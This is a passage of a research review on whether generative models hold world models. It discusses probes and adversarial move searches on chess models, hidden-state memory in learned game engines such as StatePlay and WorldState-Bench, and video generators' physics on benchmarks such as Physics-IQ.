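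All three models did well on the usual measures of whether they had learned the map. Nearly every next direction they predicted followed a real street, and a linear probe could read the current intersection from their activations at least 91 per cent of the time. The model trained on shortest routes found the true shortest path for 97 per cent of new pairs of places, yet it failed the compression test for nine states in ten. The model trained with simulated traffic had ten times as much data, but of much the same kind of journey, and scored about equally badly. The model trained on random walks did much better, which suggests that variety matters as well as quantity.

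Even the random-walk model passed the compression test for only half the states, although a probe could read its location with 99 per cent accuracy. When the researchers checked only the next direction, the model scored 100 per cent. Its errors appeared further along the route, where it accepted a continuation after reaching a corner one way but rejected the same continuation after reaching that corner another way. A probe can therefore decode a location even if not all of the model's later predictions depend on it consistently.

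To see what was wrong, the researchers drew the map that each model's routes implied, using real streets wherever they fitted and adding false ones only when necessary. The random-walk model's map contained streets that pointed in impossible directions and crossed over other streets. To test whether these flaws could have come from a good map and a few slips in writing out the routes, the researchers drew another map from correct routes corrupted at the same error rate. That map looked much more like Manhattan.

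The defects mattered when a driver had to leave the planned route. In one version of the experiment, the researchers replaced some directions with whichever legal one the model had ranked lowest, while making sure that the destination stayed within reach. At a rate of 1 per cent, the shortest-route model's share of valid journeys fell from 99 to 66 per cent, and at 10 per cent it fell to 6. The random-walk model still completed 93 per cent when half the directions were detours. (Vafa and others put a similar question to models of planetary orbits in 2025.)

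### Searching for an illegal move

The threshold in these tests leaves room for argument about what a model accepts. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, avoid it by testing soundness, which depends only on the move a model actually makes. Let $W(s)$ be the set of legal moves after a list of moves $s$, and $m(s)$ the model's choice. The model is sound if

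$$m(s) \in W(s) \quad \text{for every legal } s \text{ after which a legal move exists}$$

One counterexample proves that a model is unsound. According to theoretical results cited by Balogh and Jelasity, no method can guarantee to learn all and only the legal sequences from examples, but learning to produce only legal ones is possible under reasonable assumptions.

Researchers trained 24 chess models with 12 layers each, four on each of six collections of games. Three collections held random legal games, numbering 500,000, 2 million and 10 million. The others held 500,000 high-quality games, 8 million games in which Stockfish played White, and 16 million human games from Lichess. For each collection, one model was trained to predict the next move in the game and another to spread its probability evenly over the legal moves. The other two used the same two objectives, but the researchers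 trained a linear board probe together with each network, hoping this would make it track the position better.

The models trained on the three largest collections were tested on ordinary games they had not seen, and chose legal moves 99.75 to 99.98 per cent of the time, which is one illegal move in every 400 to 5,000.

Balogh and Jelasity then let each model play Black against opponents designed to expose errors. Their most effective opponent always plays legally itself. Before each move it goes through its options, calculates the highest probability that the model $M$ would give to any illegal reply, and picks the move that makes this probability largest:

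$$a^* = \underset{a \in W(s)}{\arg\max}\ \max_{b \notin W(sa)} M(b \mid sa)$$

The researchers started 1,000 games against each model from ten-move openings in that model's training data. This opponent provoked an error in at least 97 per cent of games against each of the twelve models trained on random games. A variant that maximises the total probability of illegal replies did almost as well against the other models, except the four trained to predict the next move in the Stockfish and Lichess collections. Against those four, it succeeded in 42 to 66 per cent of games.

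These figures count a game as a failure if the model made an illegal move or marked the game as over too soon. For the model trained to predict the next move on 10 million random games, half of all games ended because the model marked them as over too soon, and 44.5 per cent ended in an illegal move. Both errors break the rules, but only some of the failures suggest that the model represented the board incorrectly.

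No training game was longer than 150 moves, and many models became very unreliable beyond that point. Balogh and Jelasity take this as a sign that the models have no abstract board that works regardless of game length. However, networks of this design learn a separate set of numbers for each place in the sequence, and training never adjusts the numbers for places beyond the end of the longest game. Such a network would probably fail there even if it had tracked the board perfectly until then. This matters most for the models that learned to spread their probability over all legal moves, because they play aimlessly and their games run long. The Lichess version failed in 91 per cent of games against an opponent that moved at random, but those games lasted about 130 moves after the opening.

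The researchers also trained 24 models with the newer LLaMA architecture, and some could play legally beyond 150 moves. The same attack worked on them too, so the length limit is not the main explanation.

### Sound only on familiar ground

The Lichess model trained on next moves looked the most robust. It failed in only 11 per cent of games against a random opponent, and the strongest attack succeeded in about 39 per cent. Balogh and Jelasity suspected that the model was staying close to the games it was trained on. A model that imitates good players gives most of its probability to a few sensible moves, which tend to lead to familiar positions.

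They therefore began the games with random legal moves that were not in the training data. The strongest attack succeeded in 67 per cent of games after 20 such moves, 79 per cent after 40, and 86 per cent after 60. The random opponent's success rose to 50 per cent. The championship Othello model and the shortest-route model had also failed more often when detours took them off familiar paths.

We would also expect this pattern if the chess models used local rules like those in Othello-GPT, though nobody has shown that they do. A network with many small rules could play thousands of ordinary games almost without error and still fail in a position that needed a combination it had rarely practised. A learned game engine that tracked the key in this way might open the right chests for players who took the usual corridor but the wrong ones for players who took an unusual route.

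### A board in the last layer

Balogh and Jelasity also conclude that in most of their models, the board position a probe reads has no causal role in choosing the next move. This appears to contradict the editing experiments.

Part of the evidence comes from an opponent that picks whichever legal move makes the board probe least accurate. If the network relied on what the probe reads, it should then make many illegal moves. The opponent did make the probe less accurate, but it was often no better than random play at provoking illegal moves. Against the next-move model trained on 10 million random games, it provoked one in 54 per cent of games, compared with 67 per cent for the random opponent.

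The researchers also compared two gradients, the direction in which the last layer's activations would have to change to improve the board reading and the direction that would improve the move prediction. The average cosine distance between them was 0.97 to 1.00, where 1 means perpendicular. The two tasks therefore seem to use separate parts of the activations. But an average can hide some connection, because cases where the gradients point the same way cancel cases where they point in opposite ways.

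Their remaining evidence concerns the illegal moves that the models did make against the probe-confusing opponent. They report a ratio for each model but define it in two incompatible ways. The table's caption defines it as the share of these moves that would have been legal on the probe's board, while the main text defines it as the share that were illegal on that board too. For models trained on the three largest collections, the ratio is between 2 and 19 per cent. If the caption is right, most of the illegal moves were also illegal on the probe's board, and the models played them anyway. If the text is right, most would have been legal on the probe's board, so the models might have been following a mistaken board, which would support a causal link. Only the caption's definition fits the researchers' conclusion, so the error is probably in the text.

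All these probes read the last layer. After that layer, the network only takes a weighted sum of the activations to get probabilities for the next part of a move. A weighted sum can't determine from a list of pieces whether a bishop's path is clear, so earlier layers must already have computed the possible moves. Any board position the probes find in the last layer may be left over from that computation. We should expect it to have little effect on the move, even if the network's middle layers depend completely on the board.

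The earlier experiments support this explanation. Li and colleagues found that edits starting in the fourth layer changed the probe's reading and the moves to match, but edits confined to the deepest layers changed only the reading. In Karvonen's models, the board was easiest to read about three-quarters of the way through the layers. Balogh and Jelasity's results therefore show only that the copy of the board in the last layer has little influence on the move, not that their models ignore the board.

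A nearly perfect board reading does not ensure legal play. In the Lichess model trained together with a probe, the probe read practically every square correctly on ordinary test games. The strongest attack still led that model to make illegal moves in about 35 per cent of games from familiar openings and 80 per cent after 60 random moves. Training the model with the probe had made almost no difference to how reliably it kept to legal moves.

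Some of these failures may come from misapplying a rule to a correct representation of the board. The most common errors included trying to move a piece that was blocked or could not answer a check, and making moves such as jumping over other pieces or putting a king next to the opposing king. Trying to move a piece from an empty square would be clearer evidence that the representation was wrong.

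Nobody has yet combined the two kinds of experiment. Researchers could probe the middle layers of these 24 models, instead of the last, in positions where the models play illegal moves. If the illegal move would be legal on the board they find there, the network represents a piece's position incorrectly. If the board is right, they could edit it and see whether the move changes. A move that changed as the rules require would show that the network was using the board but applying some rule badly. If the move stayed the same, the network was probably producing it without using the board.

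## What learned game engines keep when it leaves the screen

The Othello and chess models received every move of the game they had to continue, but a learned game engine usually receives only the last few seconds of play. Once something leaves the screen, it may soon be missing from the engine's input too.

A conventional engine avoids this problem by keeping the state separate from the picture. It updates the state $s_t$ with the player's action $a_t$ and then draws an observation $o_{t+1}$ from the result:

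$$s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t), \qquad o_{t+1} = g(s_{t+1})$$

In *From Pixels to States*, Li and colleagues illustrate this loop with the action game *Black Myth: Wukong*. When the player presses the attack key, the engine checks the character's stamina, whether the attack is still recharging, and whether the boss is in a vulnerable phase. It settles the outcome, such as a miss or a wound, and only then draws it. An engine like GameNGen has no $s$ in its loop. It draws the next frame from the last $n$ frames and actions:

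$$o_{t+1} \sim p(o \mid o_{t-n+1}, \ldots, o_t,\; a_{t-n+1}, \ldots, a_t)$$

With no other memory, such an engine can take the key into account only while those frames still hold some evidence of it.

### From three seconds to a minute

GameNGen kept little from beyond its three-second window except what DOOM displays in every frame. Oasis, which the companies Decart and Etched presented in 2024, took the same approach to Minecraft. Minecraft is harder to simulate this way because players dig, build and carry things, and most of their changes are out of view at any moment. Li and colleagues class both Oasis and GameNGen as engines whose only state is a window of recent frames, and they warn that a scene may silently change once it leaves that window.

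*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), which presents a Minecraft simulator and agent called Dreamer 4, lists typical errors of earlier Minecraft simulators. Those simulators changed the item the player was holding and showed structures the player had never built. Minecraft normally shows the held item on the screen, so a short context window can't fully explain these errors.

Dreamer 4's developers tested their simulator by training an agent inside it. If the simulator let players collect iron without the right tool, the agent would learn habits that fail in the real game. The agent made a stone pickaxe in over 90 per cent of episodes, made an iron one in 29 per cent, and found diamonds in 0.7 per cent. Compared with only imitating human players, practice in the simulator helped most at the hardest of these milestones. The simulator must therefore have reproduced enough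 of the game correctly to be useful, although an agent can also do well by avoiding the situations that its simulator gets wrong.

Genie 3's minute of visual memory would be enough for a ten-second walk from the key to the chest, but not if the player explored for two minutes on the way.

A longer memory also helps only if the engine can find what is in it. *Addressable Memory for Video World Models* (Wu, Elflein and colleagues, 2026) studied interactive generators that store earlier frames in a growing memory. Once a session ran longer than those used in training, the generators could no longer reliably retrieve the stored frames, because they locate a frame partly by how far back it lies and had never been trained on such distances. An engine can therefore use at most what fits in its memory window, and it may use much less.

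### Where the state can live

Li and colleagues classify learned engines by how they represent the game's state. Most, including GameNGen and Oasis, keep it in the pixels. These engines can build on large video generators, and training them requires no labels except the recorded actions. But they learn the game's rules only as correlations between pictures and key presses, which can lead to errors, as when GameNGen makes an enemy appear because the player is shooting.

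Other engines keep a *learned latent*, a compact list of numbers that the network updates at every step. GameGAN, an early system, used one to simulate Pac-Man. A latent could keep track of the key through a walk of any length. But it is usually trained to help predict pictures, so it may not store a fact that rarely affects them. Li and colleagues consider learned latents unreliable when the cause of a change is invisible, as when the same blow kills one enemy but only wounds another with more health left.

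The remaining option is to write the state out as named variables or text. People can then read and check it, but training such an engine requires recordings labelled with the true state, and these are scarce. Li and colleagues collected over 90 hours of *Wukong* with states exported from the game.

A learned game engine can output a readable game state and still generate pictures that contradict it. AnimeGamer predicts attributes such as a character's stamina at every step, but these predictions do not directly drive its pictures, so an exhausted character might still sprint.

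Designers also have to choose what to store. *Marionette* (2026) predicts 276 numbers that describe the physical configuration of a scene. A fixed procedure turns these into a video of moving poses, and a generator then adds the final appearance. This should help a figure keep its shape and position, but the numbers would not include a key in the figure's pocket unless the designers added one for it.

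### The place and what happened there

If the player opens the chest, leaves the room and comes back, an engine that stores old frames might retrieve a view from before the chest was opened and show the chest closed. Li and colleagues give the example of a player who demolishes a building and later finds it intact because the memory has restored the earlier view. The stored frame is accurate, but it is a bad guide to how the place should look now because it predates the player's change.

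*WorldFoundry* (Tian, Hou and colleagues, 2026) builds this distinction into its definition of a world model. It counts a state as persistent only if an intervention leaves a trace in it that constrains later predictions. By this standard, a felled tree that stayed felled would be stronger evidence of persistence than Genie 3's trees, which look the same when the user turns back.

Some recent systems are meant to estimate the present state of the world instead of replaying the past. ActWorld, described in *From Pixels to States*, is designed to keep the frames in which an event changed an object. PERSIST keeps a three-dimensional latent scene and updates all of it over time, including the parts out of view.

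*Out of Sight, Out of Mind?* (Ma, Liufu and Gkioxari, 2026) tested whether processes continue while they are out of view. Each of its 225 tasks starts a process, such as a match burning or water filling a glass, and then the camera turns away and back or something temporarily blocks the view. An AI judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, discarded clips in which the process never started or never went out of sight. It checked the remaining clips for whether the process had progressed, the physics was plausible and the scene was still coherent.

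| Generator | Process moved on | Scene stayed coherent | Passed every check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veo 3 | 17.4% | 66.5% | 8.7% |
| Sora 2 Pro | 13.1% | 69.7% | 8.1% |
| Genie 3 | 2.9% | 27.3% | 0.0% |
| HY-WorldPlay | 0.0% | 88.2% | 0.0% |

HY-WorldPlay, which lets the user steer the camera as Genie 3 does, shows the difference between the two kinds of memory most clearly. It usually kept the scene coherent, but the process never advanced. Genie 3 did badly on both. That result is hard to reconcile with its makers' examples of consistent scenery, though they chose those examples themselves.

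Veo 3 and Sora 2 Pro could depict many of these processes in plain view. When Ma and colleagues left the view unblocked, the process advanced in 84.6 per cent of clips, compared with 17.4 per cent when they blocked it. Some of the drop may come from the longer prompt, which has to describe the obstruction as well as the process. But the frames before the interruption showed the match alight, so the generators had the information they needed.

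Extra memory did not help. Ma and colleagues found that designs with a memory module were even more likely to freeze the scene. *Benchmarking whether video world models remember off-screen change* similarly reports that giving a model more of the scene it had already generated mostly helped it show the old view again, without making the hidden outcome right. Across the models tested, two measures of consistency were almost perfectly correlated with each other, both while the scene was visible (0.97) and after the camera returned (0.94). But the visible scores were only loosely related to the scores on return. This supports LeCun's claim that good-looking output is poor evidence of understanding, although visible consistency is not quite the same as realism.

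In *MemoBench*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared generated videos with 360 reference clips of objects that change while out of view. They too found that current models often produce coherent video but struggle to update the hidden object.

### A ball under a cup

In the shell game, a performer hides a ball under one of several identical cups and then swaps the cups. Every swap is visible, but no later frame shows where the ball is. A viewer has to remember the ball's position and update it whenever a swap moves the cup hiding it. If the cups at positions 2 and 3 change places, a ball at 2 moves to 3, a ball at 3 moves to 2, and a ball anywhere else stays put.

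The game therefore tests whether a system updates a state or only refers back to earlier frames. With a window of 64 frames at 20 frames a second and half a second per swap, the opening view of the ball would drop out after six swaps, and an engine that had not tracked the ball could then locate it only by chance.

A system that ignores the swaps can still score well on short shell games. With five cups in a row and only neighbours changing places, a ball that starts under an end cup is still there after one random swap three times out of four. *Non-Commutative State Tracking with Input-Dependent Low-Rank Updates in Mamba-3* (2026), which trained models on games of up to 16 swaps, therefore compares them with a baseline that uses only the starting cup and the number of swaps. It also tests them on games of up to 32 swaps, where a learned habit is less likely to be enough. A model that tracked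 each swap correctly 98 per cent of the time and never recovered from a mistake would still be right in 72 per cent of games after 16 swaps, but in only 52 per cent after 32.

Joonghyuk Shin and colleagues test video generators with the cup-swapping game in *Can Video World Models Track Unobserved World States?* (2026). According to Zhang and colleagues, this test examines whether a model's internal state retains the arrangement of the cups through a chain of swaps. WorldState-Bench instead tests whether a hidden fact affects the video.

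*Tracking Is Not Permanence* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) shows that the answers can differ. The paper studies V-JEPA 2, a successor to V-JEPA. Its predictor fills in the encodings of regions hidden from it. In simple rendered scenes, a ball moved into a hidden region, and the researchers compared the prediction with two versions of the scene, one with the ball there and one without it. For one model size, the prediction was closer to the version with the ball in 92 per cent of scenes at first, but in none about a quarter of a second later.

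In other scenes a box closed over the ball. For the next three and a half seconds, a probe on the encoder could detect with at least 91 per cent accuracy whether the box held a ball. But half a second after the box closed, the same probe found a ball in the predictor's output in only 2 per cent of scenes. So the encoder held the information, while the predictor almost always predicted an empty box.

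A faint trace of the moving ball still remained in the model's predictions. When the researchers also hid most of the surrounding picture, as happens in the model's training, it kept the ball for about a second. They also tested Cosmos, an NVIDIA model that generates video piece by piece. It kept a motionless hidden ball for over two seconds but lost a hidden ball when a moving box carried it along.

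A little training on balls in boxes raised V-JEPA 2's success in such scenes from 5 to 100 per cent. However, the retrained predictor kept predicting a ball even when the end of the clip showed that it had gone. These scenes are small and artificial and have no player, so the results show how a model can lose track of a hidden object, but not how often game engines do.

### One frame, two endings

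WorldState-Bench contains 50 pairs of cases like the locked chest with and without the key. In 42 of the pairs, the hidden value only selects which object responds. In one of these, a setting called `opening_mode` determines whether a curtain opens or a sign glows red. An AI judge identified how each clip ended, and it agreed with the majority of human raters on 91 per cent of a sample of 102 clips.

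Zhang and colleagues tested 11 video models. The best two, MiniMax-H3 and Wan2.2, showed both required endings in 32 per cent of pairs. The prompt for this condition, called "rule-only", stated the hidden value, both branches of the rule and the consequence of the branch that applied, so the models did not have to remember or infer the hidden value. They had to draw one of the two events that the prompt described and leave out the other.

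Zhang and colleagues then added a sentence spelling out the required final state, and MiniMax-H3's score doubled to 64 per cent. In the last condition they wrapped the same model, with its weights unchanged, in a system called Stateful Harness:

| What MiniMax-H3 received | Single clips with the right ending | Pairs with both endings right | Pairs right, with the wrong ending never shown |
|---|---|---|---|
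| Hidden value, rule and consequence | 66% | 32% | 0% |
| The same, plus the required final state | 82% | 64% | 4% |
| Instructions from the harness | 96% | 92% | 90% |

In the first condition, MiniMax-H3's two endings differed in 32 per cent of pairs, the same share it got right. So, although the researchers do not draw this conclusion, the model put the endings the right way round whenever they differed. In the other 34 pairs it showed the same ending twice. If it had chosen each clip's ending at random, it would have swapped the endings about as often as it got both right. The hidden value clearly affected the picture in some pairs, but in most it made no difference.

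The last column also shows that even when the model ended on the right event, it usually showed the forbidden one at some point in the clip. This may be because the prompt described both events. A prompt in which the door opens if the flame is red and stays sealed if it is blue could easily lead a video generator to draw an open door, even when the flame is blue.

In the harness, a small program makes this choice instead of the video model. A language model first writes the program, which contains the rules of the game. When the player acts, the program checks the stored state, determines what happens and turns the result into an instruction for the video model. Another model then analyzes the clip and proposes updates to the stored state, and the program accepts only those compatible with the rules. If the video shows the chest opening for a player without the key, the harness records a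 drawing error, and the chest stays locked in the next turn.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the rise from 64 to 92 per cent to executing the rules and to the reference material that the harness supplies, which in the reported comparison was text and the first frame. Giving MiniMax-H3 the first frame without the harness left its strict score at 4 pairs out of 50, compared with 45 with the harness. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from better instructions, which describe the settled event and omit the rule's other branch. The experiment shows that a video model can reliably draw an outcome that a program has already worked out, but it gives no evidence about what the model could have worked out by itself.

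Some other systems scored low for a different reason. HY-WorldPlay got no pair right in the rule-only condition, but 84 per cent of its clips showed no event the judge could classify. It was built mainly for moving through scenes, so it may have been unable to perform the action.

A single action also can't show whether consequences last. The harness's developers demonstrate it on episodes of 11 to 29 turns, but the paired scores cover one turn each. PlayWorld (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead has agent players pursue long-range objectives inside world models. Zhang and colleagues cite it to support the point that a responsive video doesn't guarantee lasting consequences. If an agent finds a chest and needs its contents twenty rooms later, it will discover whether the engine has kept them. But the agent may also fail because it plays badly, so the natural control is to give the same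 agent the same objective in a conventional engine.

### Health bars and skill meters

In *StatePlay*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) put the game state inside the generator. They recorded *Street Fighter 3* and, for each frame, read the timer and both fighters' health and skill meters from the game's memory. A fighter can perform a special attack only with a full skill meter, and the round ends when either fighter's health reaches zero.

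StatePlay adds a network for these numbers to a video generator about seven times the network's size. The two exchange information throughout, so the predicted health and the picture can influence each other. The user supplies the true numbers for the first frame, and the system predicts the rest. In 100 test clips judged by Gemini 3.1 Pro, StatePlay followed the game's rules 82.3 per cent of the time. The best competing engine, ReactiveGWM, scored 63.7 per cent after training on the same clips without a state network. In one of its errors, a fighter with no health left stayed on his feet and kept attacking.

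The key is a poor comparison because this game displays health and skill meters. An engine that lets a dead fighter attack has failed to act on a number shown on the screen, rather than lost information that is no longer visible.

Part of the problem was that such moments are rare in ordinary play. Lin and colleagues made sure that 40 per cent of their training clips included a win, a loss or an attempt at a special attack. Training on these clips without any state labels raised ReactiveGWM's score from 48.0 to 63.7 per cent, which is consistent with the earlier argument about rare facts. But two other engines trained the same way improved by only 6.4 and 0.7 points, so more frequent examples are not always enough.

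One version of StatePlay processed the numbers and the video in a single shared network, and another used separate but connected networks. They predicted the state almost equally well, scoring 0.943 and 0.947 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Yet the shared version followed the rules in only 64.7 per cent of clips, nearly 18 points fewer than the separate version. Two engines can therefore predict a fighter's health almost equally well and still differ greatly in whether the fighter falls down when its health runs out. The earlier distinction between facts that can be decoded from an engine's activations and facts that the engine uses applies equally to a state that the engine prints out.

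StatePlay's predictions are also off by about 5 per cent of the scale on average, which is harmless in the middle of a fight but could end a round early or late. *Programmable World Model* (2026) adds that errors in a predicted state may accumulate over a long session, and StatePlay's training clips last only five seconds. *Programmable World Model* therefore keeps the state in a small conventional engine that applies explicit rules, and uses the generator only to draw the result.

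### What success with outside state proves

If an engine improves greatly when a program is added to keep its state, the engine may have lacked an adequate record of the world. Or the program may have supplied facts that no frame had contained, in which case we can infer little about the engine from the improvement. Which explanation is right depends on what information the engine had received before the program was added.

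*The GUI Is Not the State* (2026) separates these cases unusually well, using computer screens instead of games. Two screens can look identical while the clipboard holds different text, so pressing "paste" should give different results. Of two models that saw only the current screen, neither got both results right for any pair. That score was almost inevitable and isn't a sign of ignorance, because the models received the same input in both cases and had no basis for telling them apart.

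When the models also received the raw history of earlier screens, they improved on the clipboard cases but stayed near zero on several other kinds of hidden state. A lack of information is a less convincing explanation for these failures. When a separate learned component recovered the hidden state and passed it to the same models, they got about 80 per cent of pairs right. They could use the hidden state once they had it in a convenient form, but mainly struggled to extract it.

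WorldState-Bench doesn't fit either reading well. No frame could have shown `opening_mode`, so a generator could not have learned it from the frames. But the prompt supplied the value, and in most pairs even the best models failed to apply it to the picture. The burning match and the fighter with no health are better evidence that the generators lacked something, because the frames contained the information needed.

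In the chest game, the input frames show the key being picked up only until that moment drops out of the window. An experiment could train one learned engine on the chest game and another that also receives `has_key` from a program, then vary the length of the walk. If the two did equally well on short walks and the second did better only when the walk outlasted the window, the program would be making up for a short memory. If the second already did much better after a two-second walk, the first would be failing to use a fact still in its input.

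## Whether video generators hold the physics they depict

A few frames of a ball rolling across a table show where it is and how fast it is moving, and the laws of mechanics determine its path from there. Predicting the path takes little memory, so if a generator gets it wrong, forgetting can't be the reason. This makes simple physics a good test of whether video generators learn rules or only the look of familiar clips.

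### Balls at unfamiliar speeds

Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, used a simulator to make clips of coloured balls moving in two dimensions. In the simplest clips, one ball moves sideways at constant speed. In others, two balls collide and bounce apart, or a ball with some sideways speed falls under gravity. They trained each generator, which had the same general design as Sora, on 30,000, 300,000 or 3 million clips of one kind. They then gave it the first three frames of a new clip, enough to work out the ball's speed, and measured how the ball moved in the frames it generated.

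For ball sizes and speeds within the training range, larger networks and more data reduced the error almost as far as possible. On constant motion, a network with 310 million parameters and 3 million training clips had an average velocity error of 0.012, close to the 0.010 that the measuring procedure gives for the simulator's own videos. For sizes and speeds outside that range, the same network's error was 0.427, about 35 times as large, although a ball keeps its speed whether it is fast or slow. Scale did little to help, as a medium-sized network's error went from 0.433 to 0.328 and back up to 0.358 when its training data grew a hundredfold.

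The generators did much better when only the combination of objects was new. Kang and colleagues tested this with busier scenes, in which a red ball and four other objects fall and knock into each other. They chose the four from eight kinds, such as jars, bars and balls, and kept ten of the 70 possible combinations for testing. Human judges called 67 per cent of the largest generator's clips physically abnormal after it had trained on 6 combinations. The figure fell to 18 per cent with 30 combinations and 10 per cent with 60.

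A lack of variety in the training data, rather than a shortage of clips, explains the 67 per cent failure rate. The generator trained on six combinations had a tenth as many clips as the one trained on 60, but it failed only 3 per cent of the time on new clips of its own six combinations. The training data for the Manhattan model trained on shortest routes also lacked variety.

Kang and colleagues also studied what a generator does when it doesn't apply the law. They trained one on only slow and fast balls, then gave it a ball of medium speed. In the generated video, the ball tended to speed up or slow down until it resembled one of the two groups. When the researchers narrowed the gap between the groups, the generator handled most of the missing speeds correctly. They also trained a generator on fast balls moving in both directions, then gave it a slow ball moving right. The ball sometimes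 reversed direction. They conclude that the generator copies the closest training case instead of using a general rule.

Some features matter more than others in determining which training case is closest. In one experiment, every ball in the training clips was red and every square was blue. When the generator was given frames of a red square, it turned the square into a ball as soon as those frames ended, and it likewise turned a blue ball into a square. This happened in all 1,400 tests, so colour completely outweighed shape. Kang and colleagues set other features against each other in the same way and found that colour matters most, then size, then speed, then shape.

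The training clips in that experiment fit two rules equally well: red things are round, and things keep their shape. A perfect predictor of the recordings could follow either rule, just as it could link the open chest to the key or to the left-hand door. The generator followed the first rule, even though its first three frames had already contradicted it. If every recorded player with a key wore red, a generator with the same bias might open the chest for anyone in red.

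These experiments used small networks with narrow training sets. A commercial generator was trained on videos of balls moving at almost every ordinary speed, so it may seldom have to go outside its range. The experiments are better evidence of how such a generator will fail in an unusual scene than of how often it has to generate one.

### Dominoes and a rubber duck

*Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (Motamed, Culp and colleagues, 2025) tests generators trained on ordinary video against Physics-IQ, a benchmark of 66 real experiments filmed for the purpose. The experiments cover solid objects, fluids, light, heat and magnetism. In one, a rubber duck stands in the middle of a line of falling dominoes and interrupts the chain. In others, a kettlebell or a sheet of paper drops onto a pillow. The researchers carried out each eight-second experiment twice and filmed it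 from three angles.

A generator receives either the first three seconds or only the last frame of them, usually with a description of the scene that doesn't give away the outcome. It then has to produce the remaining five seconds. The simplest of the four measures asks where things moved. The researchers mark every pixel that changed at any time in the real continuation, do the same for the generated one, and divide the overlap of the two areas by their combined area:

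$$\text{spatial overlap} = \frac{\lvert M_{\text{real}} \cap M_{\text{generated}}\rvert}{\lvert M_{\text{real}} \cup M_{\text{generated}}\rvert}$$

If the dominoes beyond the duck fall in the generated clip, the marked area becomes too large and the score drops. Two other measures account for when and how much each area moved, and the last compares the frames pixel by pixel. Real dominoes never fall exactly the same way twice, so the two real takes of an experiment overlap by only 0.68 on average. The researchers scaled the combined score so that a second real take would get 100.

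The best of eight generators, Google's VideoPoet, scored 29.5 after seeing three seconds of film, with a spatial overlap of 0.20. Sora came last with 10.0, though its clips were easily the most realistic. When Motamed and colleagues gave Google's model Gemini 1.5 Pro a real clip and a generated one and asked which was generated, it answered correctly only 55.6 per cent of the time for Sora's clips, where guessing would give 50. For every other generator, it was correct at least 74.8 per cent of the time.

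Across the eight generators, realism and physics had a correlation of -0.46, which was not statistically significant. This gives some support to LeCun's claim that realistic output is poor evidence of understanding, but with eight generators a correlation has to be stronger than about ±0.7 to reach significance, so the test could have missed a fairly strong relationship. Sora also has a large influence on the result, and its low score is not due only to physics. It often cut to another shot although the prompt asked for a fixed camera, and Motamed and colleagues expect that a version that kept to a single fixed shot would score much higher.

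Individual clips are harder to dismiss. When Runway's Gen 3 continued a scene of a burning match going into a glass of water, it added a candle as the flame touched the water, and the match lit the candle. In a trial run, another generator, Lumiere, turned a red pool table green as soon as it took over the scene. Most pool tables are green, so this looks like the copying that Kang and colleagues found in much smaller networks. The generators did get some physics right, as when VideoPoet convincingly showed paint being smeared across glass.

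### Newer generators and a corrected benchmark

Physics-IQ scores have roughly doubled since January 2025, when the best were 22.8 for models starting from a single frame and 29.5 for models starting from video. *Cosmos 3* (2026), NVIDIA's report on its 2026 family of models, gives the largest one 43.8 from a single frame and 59.7 from video. NVIDIA measured these scores itself, and by then other teams had begun to design methods specifically to do well on Physics-IQ.

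Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026) also showed, in *Physics-IQ Verified*, that the scores depend on more than physics. They audited the 198 clips that generators have to reproduce and found unclear prompts for 69 of them. Some prompts were false, and others didn't say whether an action had already happened. In 59 clips, something irrelevant moved, such as part of the apparatus, and the original scoring treated that movement as physics. They rewrote the prompts, removed the irrelevant movement from the measurements and gave every clip equal weight. They then tested six generators that start from a single frame.

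| Generator | Original prompts | Rewritten prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Grok Imagine Video | 32.7 | 34.8 |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 31.7 | 33.4 |
| Wan 2.2 | 34.8 | 32.2 |
| Cosmos3-N | 23.3 | 29.1 |
| Sora 2 | 15.7 | 26.5 |
| P-Video | 23.8 | 25.3 |

Both columns use the corrected measurements and the new scoring, so they aren't directly comparable with the figures for the largest Cosmos model. Even with clear instructions, none of the six scores much more than a third of what a second real take would.

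Sora 2 scored 42.8 on the original benchmark in a single run from October 2025, but runs from April 2026 with the same prompts averaged 12.7, with about eight times the pixel error. Rewritten prompts raised the April score to 25.3, largely because they stopped the camera from moving. The drop probably doesn't mean that Sora 2 got worse at physics. Small differences on this benchmark are therefore weak evidence about physics, but the gap between all of these generators and a real second take is too large for camera movement alone to explain.

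The benchmark also assumes that each experiment has one correct continuation. Rädsch and colleagues point out that a physically possible generated clip can still lose marks because the ball bounced a different way.

### Running the sampler backwards

A video generator may encode information about physics somewhere in its network even when its output is poor. In *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026) looked for this information with probes. They wanted activations for clips they already knew to be possible or impossible, but a video generator computes its activations while turning noise into a clip of its own.

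They solved this by running the sampler in reverse. Instead of moving from noise along the velocity $u$ that the network computes, they start with a compressed version of an existing clip and step the other way:

$$x_{t-\Delta} = x_t - \Delta\,u(x_t, c, t)$$

An exact reversal would need the velocity at the earlier point, $x_{t-\Delta}$, but that point is what the step is supposed to find. The velocity at $x_t$ is a good substitute if the steps are small. After 100 steps the clip has become noise, and the researchers have a full set of activations for each step. Running the sampler forwards from that noise reproduces the original clip with only minor flaws.

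The clips came from IntPhys and InfLevel, two collections of matched videos in which one version of an event is possible and the other is not. In an impossible version, an object might vanish while out of sight. The researchers trained linear probes on 60 per cent of the clips to tell the two kinds apart and tested them on the rest, one clip at a time. The probes for WAN-1.3B, a small version of Wan, were right 81.27 per cent of the time on activations from the middle of the reversed process, averaged over all the network's layers.

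The same kind of probe reached 71.36 per cent on ViT-L, one size of V-JEPA 2. Two other video generators, CogVideoX-2B and LTX-2B, also beat that score. These results challenge LeCun's argument that predicting pixels is a poor way to learn about the world, because V-JEPA 2 should benefit from predicting encodings instead. But the comparison uses averages over layers, which put a network at a disadvantage if it concentrates the information in a few of them. The systems also differed in training data and computing power.

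The nearly 98 per cent that Quanta reported for V-JEPA doesn't contradict this result. Earlier studies showed the system both versions of an event and asked which was impossible, an easier task than judging a single clip. In Esmati and colleagues' own test with pairs, the generators matched or exceeded V-JEPA 2.

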